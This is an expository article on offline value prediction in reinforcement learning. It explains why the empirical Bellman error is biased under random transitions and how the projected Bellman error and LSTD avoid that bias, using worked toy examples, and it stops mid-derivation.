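# Empirical Bellman error and projected Bellman error in offline value prediction

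## Predicting a policy's value from logged data

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each decision brings an immediate reward and affects the situation in which the next one is made. A policy is a rule for making these decisions, and its value function predicts the long-run reward from following that rule from a given starting point. Offline value prediction, often called off-policy evaluation, estimates this function from records of another policy's decisions, without running the new policy. This is useful when trials are expensive or dangerous. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, give the examples of doctors judging a treatment plan and traders backtesting a strategy before deploying it.

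Many methods for this task rest on the Bellman equation, which only the true value function satisfies everywhere. A candidate function's Bellman error is the amount by which it violates the equation. A natural approach is to choose the candidate with the smallest error on the log, but the result depends on how that error is measured.

### The decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of states s, actions a, a reward R(s,a) between 0 and some R_max, a transition rule P(s'|s,a) that gives the probability of each next state s', a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns to each state a probability for each action. Its discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is at most R_max/(1−γ).

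Write π for the target policy, the one whose value is in question. Its Q-function, Q^π(s,a), is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Two pieces of shorthand help. For any function f of states and actions, f(s,π) is the average of f(s,a) over the actions π would choose in s. The Bellman operator T turns f into a new function:

(Tf)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[f(s',π)], with s' drawn from P(·|s,a).

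Tf is a one-step lookahead that adds the immediate reward to the discounted value f assigns to the next state. The true Q-function satisfies Q^π = TQ^π, and it is the only function that does so over all state-action pairs. This is because applying T to two functions multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ. If f = Tf and g = Tg, the largest gap between f and g is at most γ times itself, so it must be zero because γ < 1.

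A process with one state and two actions, taken from *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), illustrates this. The action "left" gives reward 1, "right" gives reward 0, both lead back to the same state, and γ = 0.9. The target policy always goes left. If we write a function as the pair (value of left, value of right), the Bellman operator T maps (x, y) to (1 + 0.9x, 0.9x). Applying T repeatedly to (0, 0) gives (1, 0), (1.9, 0.9), (2.71, 1.71), and so on, converging to (10, 9). This limit is Q^π, the fixed point of T.

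### What the log contains

If P and R were known, the calculation above would be enough. In the offline setting they are unknown, and the analyst has only a fixed set of n transitions (s, a, r, s'). For simplicity, analysts usually assume that the transitions are independent, with each state-action pair drawn from a data distribution μ and the environment then supplying r and s'. Real logs consist of trajectories whose steps depend on one another, which complicates the statistics but doesn't change the issues here. The distribution μ depends on the policy that produced the log, called the behaviour policy, and on how the environment responded to it.

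In the offline setting, the analyst cannot collect more data, so if the log never shows some action in some state, that gap remains. There is also no simulator, so each recorded visit to a pair (s,a) comes with a single next state, and the analyst cannot go back and draw a second one. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) adopts the same restriction and notes that only certain simulated environments allow repeated draws from one state. Having only one next state per visit is the source of the bias in the squared temporal-difference error.

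### The value error, which the data do not reveal

The goal is to make the value error, f − Q^π, small, usually as measured by its mean square under μ. Computing this error requires Q^π, which is unknown. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, use a pair of tiny processes to make the stronger point that even unlimited data may not determine the value error.

The same prediction can have different value errors in two processes that generate the same data. In the first process, a single state gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The second has two states, one that always gives 0 and one that always gives 2, and at each step the process stays or switches with equal probability. The predictor cannot tell these two states apart, so in both processes it predicts a single value w. Both processes produce random sequences of 0s and 2s with the same distribution. Suppose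 γ = 0, so that a state's value is its expected next reward, and w = 1. The prediction is exactly right in the first process, but in the second the true values are 0 and 2, so the mean squared value error is 1.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because the best w is 1 in both cases. Sutton and Barto show why the best w is the same. Suppose the log comes from the target policy itself. The analyst can then compare f with the return G that followed each state. The average of (G − f)² equals the mean squared value error plus the variance of the returns, which does not depend on f. Minimising this observable average therefore also minimises the unobservable value error, and prediction becomes ordinary regression.

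Offline, the trouble is that the log holds the returns of the wrong policy.

### Reweighting whole trajectories

Importance sampling corrects for the difference between the target policy π and the behaviour policy π_b by weighting each logged trajectory's return by the probability of its actions under π divided by their probability under π_b. Over H steps, this weight is the product of H ratios π(a|s)/π_b(a|s). The weighted return is an unbiased estimate of the target policy's expected return, as long as π_b gives some probability to every action that π might take. The method needs no value function or model of the environment, and the states don't have to be Markov.

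A trajectory's weight is the product of its per-step ratios, so if a single ratio can be as large as c, the weight over H steps can be as large as c^H. The number of trajectories that the standard guarantee requires grows at the same rate. This wastes data, as Jiang and Xie's one-state process shows. Suppose the log comes from tossing a fair coin between left and right, trajectories last 20 steps, and the target policy always goes left. Only about one trajectory in 1,048,576 is all lefts. It gets a weight of 1,048,576, and every other trajectory gets a weight of zero. Yet a thousand logged steps contain about 500 tries of each action, which is plenty to estimate both actions' values.

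A milder mismatch only delays the problem. Yin and colleagues analyse a ring of states on which the behaviour policy steps right with probability η and the target policy with probability 1−η. The variance of the weight after H steps is A^H − 1, with A = (η³ + (1−η)³)/(η(1−η)). For η = 0.4, A is 7/6. The weight always averages 1, but its variance is above 2,200 at 50 steps and close to five million at 100.

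Later actions can't affect a reward, so an estimator can multiply each reward by only the ratios up to its own time step. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that at finite horizons this does not always lower the variance, though they also give conditions under which the reduction is exponential. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that when every distinct history counts as its own state, the variance of any unbiased estimator is at least a sum of terms that contain the squared cumulative ratios. Without further knowledge of the problem, then, unbiased estimators can't avoid this variance.

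It also helps to know that different histories can lead to the same state. In the one-state process, all 2²⁰ action sequences pass through a single state, and a method that treats them as unrelated ignores this. For small finite processes, Yin and colleagues list a squared error of exp(H)/n for importance sampling, compared with H²/n times two bounded ratios for methods that pool data by state and action.

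### The Bellman equation as a substitute

The Bellman equation lets us pool logged transitions from different policies. For a logged transition (s,a,r,s'), the average of r + γf(s',π) over s' is exactly (Tf)(s,a). The policy that chose a doesn't matter because T takes the pair (s,a) as given. The target policy enters only through f(s',π), which we can compute from f without more logged data. This calculation uses no importance ratios, so it avoids multiplying them into a product that can become very large.

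The Bellman equation lets an analyst check a value estimate f one step at a time. If f agreed with Tf at every state-action pair, f would be Q^π and the value error would be zero. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) describe the Bellman error as a measurable proxy for value error, which typically can't be measured, but they also criticize it. The guarantee that f equals Q^π requires zero Bellman error at every pair, whereas a log contains only some pairs and a fitted function nearly always has some error left.

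### Function classes, distance and projection

A large state space has too many state-action pairs to store a separate number for each, so the analyst fixes a class F of candidate functions and searches within it. F could be all the functions a given neural network can express. The linear case is the best understood theoretically. In this case, a feature map φ(s,a) gives each pair d numbers, and F contains the functions f(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ for all weight vectors θ. A table with one entry per pair is the special case in which each pair has its own indicator feature.

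Searching for the closest function requires a distance. The μ-weighted length of a function g is defined by

‖g‖²_μ = Σ μ(s,a) g(s,a)²,

so that errors at common pairs count for more than errors at rare ones. The projection Πg is the member of F closest to g in this distance. For linear features it has a closed form, Π = Φ(ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀD, where the rows of Φ are the feature vectors and D is the diagonal matrix of the μ's. It is nothing more exotic than weighted least squares.

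Suppose there are two pairs and one feature, with values 1 and 2, so that F contains the functions (θ, 2θ). With equal weights, projecting g = (3, 1) onto F gives θ = (1·3 + 2·1)/(1² + 2²) = 1 and Πg = (1, 2). The residual (2, −1) is orthogonal to the feature because 1·2 + 2·(−1) = 0. If the data distribution is instead μ = (0.8, 0.2), the weighted formula gives θ = 2.8/1.6 = 1.75 and Πg = (1.75, 3.5). The fit is now closer to g at the first pair and farther from it at the second, although only the frequencies in the log have changed.

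### Realizability, completeness and coverage

Most guarantees in this field combine assumptions about F with an assumption about μ. Realizability says that F contains the right answer:

Q^π ∈ F.

In the one-state example, a single feature equal to 10 for left and 9 for right makes F the set of functions (10θ, 9θ), and θ = 1 gives Q^π.

Bellman completeness says that the one-step lookahead never leaves the class:

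Tf ∈ F for every f ∈ F.

The class just described fails this test. At θ = 0 the function is (0, 0), which T maps to (1, 0), and that is not a multiple of (10, 9). The function at θ = 1 is the only one that T maps back into the class. So a class can contain the right answer but not the intermediate steps toward it. A full table, by contrast, is always complete.

In ordinary regression, an analyst who suspects that a function class is too small can enlarge it without worsening the best available fit. Enlarging a class also preserves realizability, but it can break completeness, as Chen and Jiang point out (they study the optimal policy's value function, but the same reasoning applies here). For example, the class containing only Q^π = (10, 9) is complete because T leaves that function unchanged. Adding the zero function makes the class incomplete, because T maps zero to (1, 0), which is not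 in the class. Jiang and Xie call the assumption "non-monotone" and count this among the reasons why choosing a function class offline is hard.

Coverage concerns the log. Let d^π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) be the discounted frequency with which the target policy visits each pair. Coverage requires a finite, preferably small, constant C with

d^π(s,a)/μ(s,a) ≤ C for every pair.

In the coin-toss log, the target policy always chooses left and μ assigns probability one half to left, so C = 2. This holds for any horizon H, whereas the trajectory weight was 2^H.

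Linear features allow less demanding definitions of coverage. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reviews one that requires only that the target policy's average feature vector lie in directions that the logged features span. This measure can be finite when C is infinite, but most analyses that use such measures also assume completeness. The running example shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose the log contains only right, so C is infinite. The less demanding measure is the squared average feature under the target policy over the mean squared logged feature, 10²/9², or about 1.23, which looks excellent. But the log supplies only the equation 9θ = 0 + 0.9·10θ, which every θ satisfies, so the data cannot determine which function is correct.

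Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that, without completeness, realizability would not be enough in general, even with good coverage. Foster and colleagues proved in 2022 that realizability and coverage together do not suffice for sample-efficient offline value estimation, as *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) recounts. Completeness holds automatically in some environments, such as linear MDPs, where transition probabilities and rewards are linear in known features and the linear class is therefore always complete. The form of the logged data also matters. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that full trajectories are enough if every policy's Q-function is linear in the features and coverage holds, even though such a process need not be Bellman complete.

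With only individual transitions, a limited function class F and no access to Q^π, the analyst has to rely on some measure of how badly f violates f = Tf. This raises the questions of which error to minimise on the data and what its minimiser converges to as the log grows.

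## The Bellman error and the bias of its empirical version

The most direct choice is the Bellman error itself, squared and averaged. The mean squared Bellman error, or MSBE, is

MSBE(f) = E_μ[(f(s,a) − (Tf)(s,a))²],

which is the squared μ-weighted length of f − Tf. It is zero when f satisfies the Bellman equation at every pair in the support of μ. If μ covers every pair, Q^π is the only function with an MSBE of zero. Fitting f by minimising an estimate of the MSBE goes by the name of Bellman residual minimisation (BRM), "residual" being another word for the Bellman error. Schweitzer and Seidmann proposed the objective in 1985 for dynamic programming, where the analyst knows the rewards and transition probabilities and can compute Tf exactly.

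Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* that the analyst knows neither μ nor Tf in the offline setting. Not knowing μ matters little, because an average over the logged pairs approximates an average over μ. Tf is harder to estimate, because the log holds only one next state per visit.

Still, each logged transition gives a noisy reading of (Tf)(s,a), namely r + γf(s',π), which is usually called the target. The gap between f and this target is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

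δ_f = f(s,a) − r − γf(s',π).

Some authors flip the sign, which makes no difference after squaring. Since the target averages to (Tf)(s,a), the TD error is an unbiased sample of the Bellman error. The obvious estimate of the MSBE is then the average squared TD error over the log, the empirical MSBE:

(1/n) Σ (f(s,a) − r − γf(s',π))².

This estimate is biased because expectation and squaring do not commute (Kang and Jang, 2025, *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization*). If the TD error at some pair is equally likely to be +½ or −½, the Bellman error there is zero, but the average squared TD error is ¼.

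### Two losses called "empirical Bellman error"

Papers use the phrase "empirical Bellman error" for two different losses, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. Both are cases of one expression with two function arguments:

L(g; f) = E[(g(s,a) − r − γf(s',π))²].

The empirical MSBE is the sample version of L(f; f). Because f determines both the prediction and the target, changing it changes both. Zitovsky and colleagues call this the variable-target error.

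Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) instead freezes the current function f_k, sets f_{k+1} to the g in F that minimises L(g; f_k), and repeats. Zitovsky and colleagues call L(g; f_k) the fixed-target error. Deep Q-networks (DQN), the method DeepMind researchers used to play Atari games, work in a similar way. In *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning*, Avrachenkov, Borkar and colleagues (2021) distinguish the "DQN Bellman error", which takes the target as given, from the "true Bellman error", in which the parameters appear on both sides.

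The two losses measure different things. The minimiser of L(g; f_k) over all functions g is Tf_k, so a small excess loss means that g is close to Tf_k. It doesn't imply that f_k or g is close to solving f = Tf. From here on, "empirical MSBE" means the variable-target loss.

### Where the bias comes from

Fix a pair (s,a) and a function f, and write Y = r + γf(s',π) for the target. Y is random because s' is random, and its mean is (Tf)(s,a). Adding and subtracting this mean splits the TD error in two:

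δ_f = (f − Tf) + (Tf − Y).

The first bracket is the Bellman error, a fixed number at this pair. The second is noise with mean zero. Squaring gives

δ_f² = (f − Tf)² + 2(f − Tf)(Tf − Y) + (Tf − Y)².

Now average over next states. The middle term disappears, because it is a fixed number times noise with mean zero. The last term becomes the variance of Y. Averaging over μ as well gives the result on which the rest of this section depends:

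E[δ_f²] = MSBE(f) + E_μ[ Var(r + γf(s',π) | s,a) ].

The left side is the mean of the empirical MSBE for a fixed f, whatever the size of the log. As the log grows, the empirical MSBE approaches this mean rather than the true MSBE.

The identity is old, and recent work restates it for several operators. Jiang and Xie write it for the T used here as L(f; f) = MSBE(f) + L(Tf; f), where the last term is the loss of the best possible predictor of the target. Zitovsky and colleagues prove it for the optimality operator, which takes the maximum over next actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves it for the "soft" operator of entropy-regularised problems, which replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. The same proof works for each operator because it requires only that the target's mean equal the operator's output.

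### Why the same noise is harmless in regression

Ordinary regression has the same decomposition. For a label Y and a predictor h,

E[(Y − h(X))²] = E[(E[Y|X] − h(X))²] + E[Var(Y|X)].

The last term is label noise. The analyst can't remove it and usually can't measure it, but it doesn't depend on h, so it adds the same amount to every predictor's loss and doesn't change their ranking. The variance of the returns had the same effect when f was regressed on observed returns.

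The fixed-target loss is also an ordinary regression. Its noise term is the variance of r + γf_k(s',π), which depends on the frozen f_k but not on g, the function FQE optimises. Zitovsky and colleagues therefore consider it reliable to train on sampled fixed-target errors.

In the empirical MSBE, the noise term contains f, so changing f changes both the labels and how noisy they are. A candidate can therefore lower its score by satisfying the Bellman equation better, or by making r + γf(s',π) vary less across the next states that can follow a state-action pair. Sutton and Barto describe the outcome as closer to "temporal smoothing" than to accurate prediction.

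The noise term can be large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100. If a state-action pair leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 and a state worth 100, the variance of the target is 0.99² × 2,500, or about 2,450. A Bellman error of 5 at that pair, which is large when the reward is at most 1, would add only its square, 25.

### Which kinds of randomness matter

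Rewards in real logs are often noisy even when the state-action pair is fixed. Expanding the variance of the target shows when this matters:

Var(r + γf(s',π)) = Var(r) + γ² Var(f(s',π)) + 2γ Cov(r, f(s',π)).

If the reward noise is independent of the next state, the covariance is zero. Var(r) doesn't depend on f, so it raises the empirical MSBE of every candidate equally, as label noise does. If the reward depends on the next state, the covariance involves f, and the noise affects which function is chosen.

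When the dynamics are deterministic, each state-action pair has a single next state, so f(s',π) is a single number and both terms that involve f vanish. If the reward is also deterministic, the empirical MSBE is an unbiased estimate of the MSBE. Kang, Sutton and Barto, and Avrachenkov and colleagues all note this exception. Some standard test problems are deterministic, and Avrachenkov and colleagues give the example of cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. A method that minimises the empirical MSBE can therefore do well on cart-pole and still fail when the transitions are random.

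The target policy π can also add noise to the target, depending on how the analyst computes that target. With a modest number of actions, the analyst can compute the average f(s',π) exactly, so a random policy adds no noise. With very many actions, the analyst may instead draw one action a' from π and use f(s',a'). This leaves the target's mean unchanged but increases its variance by γ² times the variance of f(s',a') over a', averaged over next states. The extra variance depends on f, so it adds to the bias, even in a deterministic environment, unless π is also deterministic. The next action in the log cannot replace a' because the behaviour policy chose it.

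Methods that fit a state-value function v(s) need an importance ratio, unlike those that fit an action-value function. The Bellman equation for v averages over the target policy's actions, but the log contains the behaviour policy's actions. The ratio ρ = π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) corrects for this, and the loss becomes the average of ρ(v(s) − r − γv(s'))². Each transition has only one ratio, so the exponential growth seen with whole trajectories does not occur. The noise term is now the variance of r + γv(s') when π picks the action, so it includes the policy's randomness in the current state. The loss is therefore biased whenever the target policy is random and its actions lead to different rewards or next values, even in a deterministic environment.

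### The two-branch example

Sutton and Barto give a process small enough to solve by hand. They call it the A-split. Every episode starts in A. With probability ½ it moves to B and with probability ½ to C, and the reward is 0 either way. From B the episode ends with reward 1, and from C it ends with reward 0. There is one action in each state, so f is just a value for each of A, B and C. With γ = 1, which is safe because every episode ends after two steps, the true values are

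(A, B, C) = (½, 1, 0).

The class F contains every triple of numbers, so it is realizable and Bellman complete. The log comes from the target policy itself, so coverage is perfect as well. Half of all logged steps start in A, a quarter in B and a quarter in C. Writing a, b and c for the three candidate values, the expected squared TD error is

½ · [½(a − b)² + ½(a − c)²] + ¼(b − 1)² + ¼c².

Setting the three derivatives to zero gives a = (b + c)/2, b = (a + 1)/2 and c = a/2, so each value is the average of its neighbours. The only solution is a = ½, b = ¾ and c = ¼. B's value is too low and C's is too high.

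Only A has a random next state, and its target has variance (b − c)²/4. Since A has weight ½, the noise term in the decomposition is (b − c)²/8.

| Candidate (A, B, C) | MSBE | Noise term | Expected squared TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, 1, 0), the truth | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| (½, ¾, ¼), the minimiser | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/16 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |

Moving the values of B and C toward each other from their true values raises the MSBE only slightly at first, because the MSBE grows with the square of the move, but it reduces the noise term right away. As a result, the function in the last row, which assigns B and C the same value, has the same score as the true value function.

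If a fraction p of the episodes in a finite log went to B, the empirical MSBE has its minimum at (p, (1 + p)/2, p/2). For example, ten episodes with six visits to B give (0.6, 0.8, 0.3). As the log grows, p approaches ½ and the estimate approaches (½, ¾, ¼). The estimator is inconsistent because it converges to the wrong values. The log contains B's value without any noise, since every visit to B ends with a reward of exactly 1, but the estimate still misses it because B's value also appears in the targets for A.

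FQE avoids this problem here. Starting from (0, 0, 0) with unlimited data, the first regression gives (0, 1, 0), and the second gives (½, 1, 0), which doesn't change in later rounds. The loss is 0 after the first round, when A's value is still wrong, and 1/8 after the second, when every value is right. So a fixed-target loss is a poor measure of accuracy, even when minimising it leads to the right values.

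Whether the minimiser gets A right depends on the log. This matters because episodes start in A, and the average return is often all the analyst wants. Suppose half of the recorded episodes begin in B instead of A. The weights on A, B and C are then ⅓, ½ and ⅙, and the expected squared TD error has its minimum at (0.6, 0.9, 0.3), where it is 0.05, compared with about 0.083 at the true values. The estimated return from A is now 0.6 instead of the true 0.5, although F is still the class of all functions and the log still covers every state. A mismatch of this kind is usual in offline prediction.

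The distortion does not always flatten f. Suppose the reward of 1 arrives on the step from A to B, and B and C both end with reward 0. The true values are (½, 0, 0), so the true function gives B and C the same value. The expected squared TD error, however, has its minimum at (½, −¼, ¼). The reward now varies with the next state, and giving B a lower value than C makes the reward and the next value covary negatively, which offsets some of that variation.

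Finally, suppose the environment is deterministic and A has two actions, one leading to B and one to C, which the target policy chooses with equal probability. The original problem recurs if we fit a state-value function, with the minimum at (½, ¾, ¼). An action-value function gives A's two actions separate values, 1 and 0, so every TD error at the true function is zero. The bias therefore depends on both the environment and the kind of value function we fit.

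### The same fault in the gradient

In practice, analysts minimise these losses by gradient descent, and the bias shows up there as a product taken in the wrong order. Let θ be the parameters of f. The gradient of the TD error is

∇δ_f = ∇f(s,a) − γ∇f(s',π).

Half the gradient of the MSBE is the μ-average of

E[δ_f | s,a] · E[∇δ_f | s,a],

a product of two averages over next states. Half the gradient of the expected squared TD error is the μ-average of

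E[δ_f · ∇δ_f | s,a],

the average of a product. Avrachenkov and colleagues identify this swap as the typical problem of naive gradient methods for the Bellman error. The difference between the two expressions is the covariance of δ_f and ∇δ_f over next states, which is exactly half the gradient of the variance term.

The two-branch example shows this difference in the derivative with respect to b at the true values, using only the steps that leave A. When the process moves to B, the TD error is ½ − 1 = −½ and its derivative is −1, so their product is ½. When it moves to C, the TD error is +½ but does not depend on b, so the product is 0. The average product is ¼, so gradient descent lowers b. The correct calculation averages the TD errors and the derivatives separately before multiplying. Their means are 0 and −½, so the product is 0 and b does not change. In Kang's words, the bias has a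 gradient that is "nonzero" at the true function. This is generally true, with exceptions such as when the possible next states all have the same true value.

Averaging each factor over the whole log and then multiplying the two averages does not fix the problem because, as Avrachenkov and colleagues point out, positive Bellman errors at some state-action pairs cancel negative ones at others. Each factor has to be averaged separately at each pair before the two averages are multiplied and the products averaged over pairs.

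TD learning instead avoids the second factor by treating the target as fixed and updating θ in proportion to δ_f · ∇f(s,a), which drops the term γ∇f(s',π). The remaining gradient, ∇f(s,a), doesn't depend on the next state, so one sample is enough for an unbiased update. However, the update is no longer the gradient of any obvious objective, and TD learning can diverge when the logged data come from a different policy.

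### Baird's remedy and the double-sampling problem

Leemon Baird proposed the residual-gradient algorithm in 1995. It follows the full gradient of the MSBE, including the part that runs through the next state, and Baird saw that a single next state is not enough to estimate it. The remedy is to draw two next states independently from the same pair (s,a), and to use one for the TD error and the other for the gradient:

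θ ← θ − α · δ_f(s'₁) · ∇δ_f(s'₂),

where α is the step size. Because the two draws are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, and the update is unbiased. The same trick estimates the MSBE itself, since δ_f(s'₁) · δ_f(s'₂) has mean (f − Tf)². At the true values of the two-branch example, this product for A is +¼ when both draws go to the same state and −¼ when they go to different ones, so it averages to the correct 0. Single estimates can be negative, which no squared quantity is, and only their average means anything.

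Sutton and Barto note that with two samples, or with deterministic transitions, the residual-gradient algorithm is a true stochastic gradient method. Under the usual step-size conditions, it converges to a minimum of the MSBE for both linear and nonlinear functions, though the minimum may be local for nonlinear ones. They also report that it is much slower than TD learning. Baird and Moore suggested in 1999 starting with faster TD-style updates and moving gradually to the residual gradient, to keep the convergence guarantee. Even when the algorithm converges, its values can be poor if several states must share one value, because of the MSBE itself rather than the sampling.

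The need for a second next state is known as the double-sampling problem. Avrachenkov and colleagues report that drawing a second next state is awkward even in some simulators and that it raises the variance of the updates. If a state-action pair occurs only once in a log, the log contains no second next state for it.

Pairs that occur more than once are a partial exception, since two separate visits to the same pair supply two independent next states. Avrachenkov and colleagues use this in their own algorithm, which averages the TD error over all stored transitions from the current pair before multiplying it by the gradient. The effect on the loss is easy to work out. If the analyst averages the TD errors of m visits to a pair and then squares the average, the expected result is

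(f − Tf)² + Var(r + γf(s',π))/m.

With m = 1 this is the empirical MSBE, and the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m. One of their test problems is managing a forest whose state is its age, from 0 to 10, with two actions, waiting and cutting. There are only 22 state-action pairs, so a modest log contains each of them many times. In a log of medical records or camera images, almost every pair is unique, so m is 1 nearly everywhere and the analyst has to estimate the missing average another way, for instance by regression across similar pairs.

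## The projected Bellman error and its fixed point

Regression across similar pairs needs a function class, and the obvious choice is F itself. Regressing the targets r + γf(s',π) onto F gives a fit that approaches ΠTf, the member of F closest to Tf, as the log grows. An analyst can then measure how far f is from ΠTf instead of from Tf.

### Bringing Tf back into the class

If F does not contain Q^π, no function in F satisfies f = Tf at every state-action pair, since only Q^π does. For example, in the one-state process with actions left and right, logged by choosing actions with a fair coin, F might fix the value of right at 0. Its functions then have the form (θ, 0), and T maps each to (1 + 0.9θ, 0.9θ). The equation f = Tf requires θ = 10 for left and θ = 0 for right, so no function in F satisfies it.

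Projection replaces Tf with the nearest function in F. Here it keeps the first entry and sets the second to 0, so ΠTf = (1 + 0.9θ, 0). The equation f = ΠTf does have a solution, θ = 10. This solution is the projected fixed point, and the projected Bellman error (PBE) measures how far any other candidate is from solving the same equation:

PBE(f) = ‖f − ΠTf‖²_μ.

For a linear class, projecting f leaves it unchanged, so f − ΠTf equals Π(f − Tf), and the PBE is the squared length of the projected Bellman error. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, White and White, 2021) traces this objective to papers from 2008 and 2009, about twenty years after Sutton introduced TD learning, whose solution minimizes it.

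In this example, the projected fixed point (10, 0) is also the member of F closest to Q^π = (10, 9), but this is not true in general. Suppose F instead contains the functions (θ, θ), which give both actions the same value. Projection then averages the two entries of Tf, giving 0.5 + 0.9θ for both actions, so the projected fixed point has θ = 5. The function in this class closest to Q^π has θ = 9.5. Because these functions do not distinguish left from right, the fixed point is computed as if the target policy earned the log's average reward of ½ per step. The result, 5, is the value of choosing actions by coin toss at every step.

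Directly finding the function closest to the true value function is harder. Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point*, notes that methods for doing this need extremely long trajectories and usually have high variance. Offline, those trajectories would also have to come from the target policy.

### What the projection leaves out

For a linear class F, Scherrer proves that

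MSBE(f) = PBE(f) + ‖Tf − ΠTf‖²_μ.

The proof is Pythagoras' theorem. Split the Bellman error into two parts:

f − Tf = (f − ΠTf) + (ΠTf − Tf).

The first bracket is the difference between two members of F, so it also belongs to F. The second is the residual of a projection, so it is orthogonal to every member of F under the μ weighting. The two brackets are therefore orthogonal, and their squared lengths sum to the squared length of f − Tf.

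The extra term is the squared size of the part of the Bellman update that F cannot express. This term depends on f, so dropping it can change which candidate scores lowest. In the class that fixes right at 0, the three quantities are as follows.

| Candidate | PBE | Part F cannot express | MSBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| θ = 5/41 ≈ 0.12 | 0.488 | 0.006 | 0.494 |
| θ = 10 | 0 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

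Raising θ reduces the Bellman error at left, but it also raises the target value for right, 0.9θ, which the function class cannot represent. The MSBE includes the resulting error at right and has its minimum near θ = 0.12. The PBE excludes that error and has its minimum at θ = 10, the correct value of left.

The identity also shows that the MSBE is never smaller than the PBE, so a small MSBE guarantees a small PBE. The PBE can be zero, however, while the MSBE is large. Scherrer interprets the extra term as a measure of how well the projection suits the Bellman operator, and Patterson and colleagues call it a projection penalty. If F is Bellman complete, Tf is in F for every candidate f, so the penalty is always zero. The two objectives then have the same value and differ only in how hard they are to estimate.

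### The formula for linear features

Let f(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ. Write φ for φ(s,a) and φ' for the average of φ(s',a') over the actions a' that the target policy would choose in s'. The TD error is then

δ_f = (φ − γφ')ᵀθ − r.

Three averages over the log determine the PBE:

C = E[φφᵀ], A = E[φ(φ − γφ')ᵀ], b = E[φr].

With d features, C and A are d×d matrices and b is a vector of length d. Multiplying the TD error by the features and averaging gives E[φδ_f] = Aθ − b. Regressing the TD error on the features therefore gives the coefficients u = C⁻¹(Aθ − b), and the fitted function φᵀu is the projected Bellman error at each pair. Its mean square is uᵀCu, so

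PBE(f) = (b − Aθ)ᵀC⁻¹(b − Aθ).

This assumes that C is invertible, meaning that no feature is a linear combination of the others on the logged data. The PBE is zero exactly when Aθ = b, which holds when the product of the TD error and each feature averages to zero. If A is also invertible, the solution is θ = A⁻¹b.

Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) replaces the averages with sums over the logged transitions:

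θ̂ = (Σ φ(φ − γφ')ᵀ)⁻¹ Σ φr.

Bradtke and Barto (1996) introduced the method for state values in *Linear Least-Squares Algorithms for Temporal Difference Learning*, using data from the policy under evaluation. Lagoudakis and Parr later extended it to Q-functions, which lets an analyst use a log from another policy without importance ratios. Buşoniu, Lazaric and colleagues (2012), in *Least-Squares Methods for Policy Iteration*, describe the computation as one pass through the log to accumulate a d×d matrix and a vector, followed by solving one linear system. The method needs no step size, and the size of the system doesn't depend on the number of states.

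### Why one next state is enough

The MSBE squares the Bellman error at each state-action pair, so estimating it without bias requires a second next state for each pair. The PBE instead multiplies the TD error by the features, averages the products over the log, and then takes a squared length. For a fixed pair, φ(s,a) is constant, so averaging φδ_f over next states gives φ·(f − Tf). The TD error enters this average linearly, so its noise averages out and no variance term appears. Each logged transition gives an unbiased sample of the vector Aθ − b.

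Noise left in the average adds a little to its square, but this addition shrinks as the log grows. In the two-branch example from the previous section, the empirical MSBE at the true values has mean 1/8 for any number of episodes. With a separate feature for each state, the sample PBE averages the TD errors at A before squaring, so its mean over N episodes is 1/(8N).

With a table, this averages over repeated visits to the same pair. Shared features extend the averaging to different pairs, so the method still works when every pair in the log is unique.

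A drawback of the PBE is that Bellman errors at different pairs can cancel. If the average product of the errors with every feature is zero, the PBE is zero. In the class that fixes the value of right at 0, the Bellman error at θ = 10 is (0, −9) and the feature is (1, 0). Their product is zero at both pairs, so the error of −9 contributes nothing to the PBE.

### LSTD as a regression with noisy inputs

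Write ψ = φ − γφ' for the difference between current and discounted next features. Minimising the empirical MSBE is then an ordinary least-squares regression of r on ψ, with the solution

θ̂ = (Σ ψψᵀ)⁻¹ Σ ψr.

The LSTD solution is (Σ φψᵀ)⁻¹ Σ φr. The only change is that the left vector in each product is φ instead of ψ.

Suppose that Q^π is in F with weights θ*, and let ψ̄ be the average of ψ over the next states that can follow (s,a). The Bellman equation is then E[r|s,a] = ψ̄ᵀθ*. If the log contained ψ̄, regressing r on ψ̄ would recover θ*, because noise in the reward is harmless label noise. But the log contains only ψ = ψ̄ + ζ, where ζ is noise from the random next state. The regression's inputs are therefore noisy as well as its labels, a problem statisticians call errors in variables.

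Noise in the inputs doesn't average out. Taking expectations gives

E[ψψᵀ] = E[ψ̄ψ̄ᵀ] + E[ζζᵀ],

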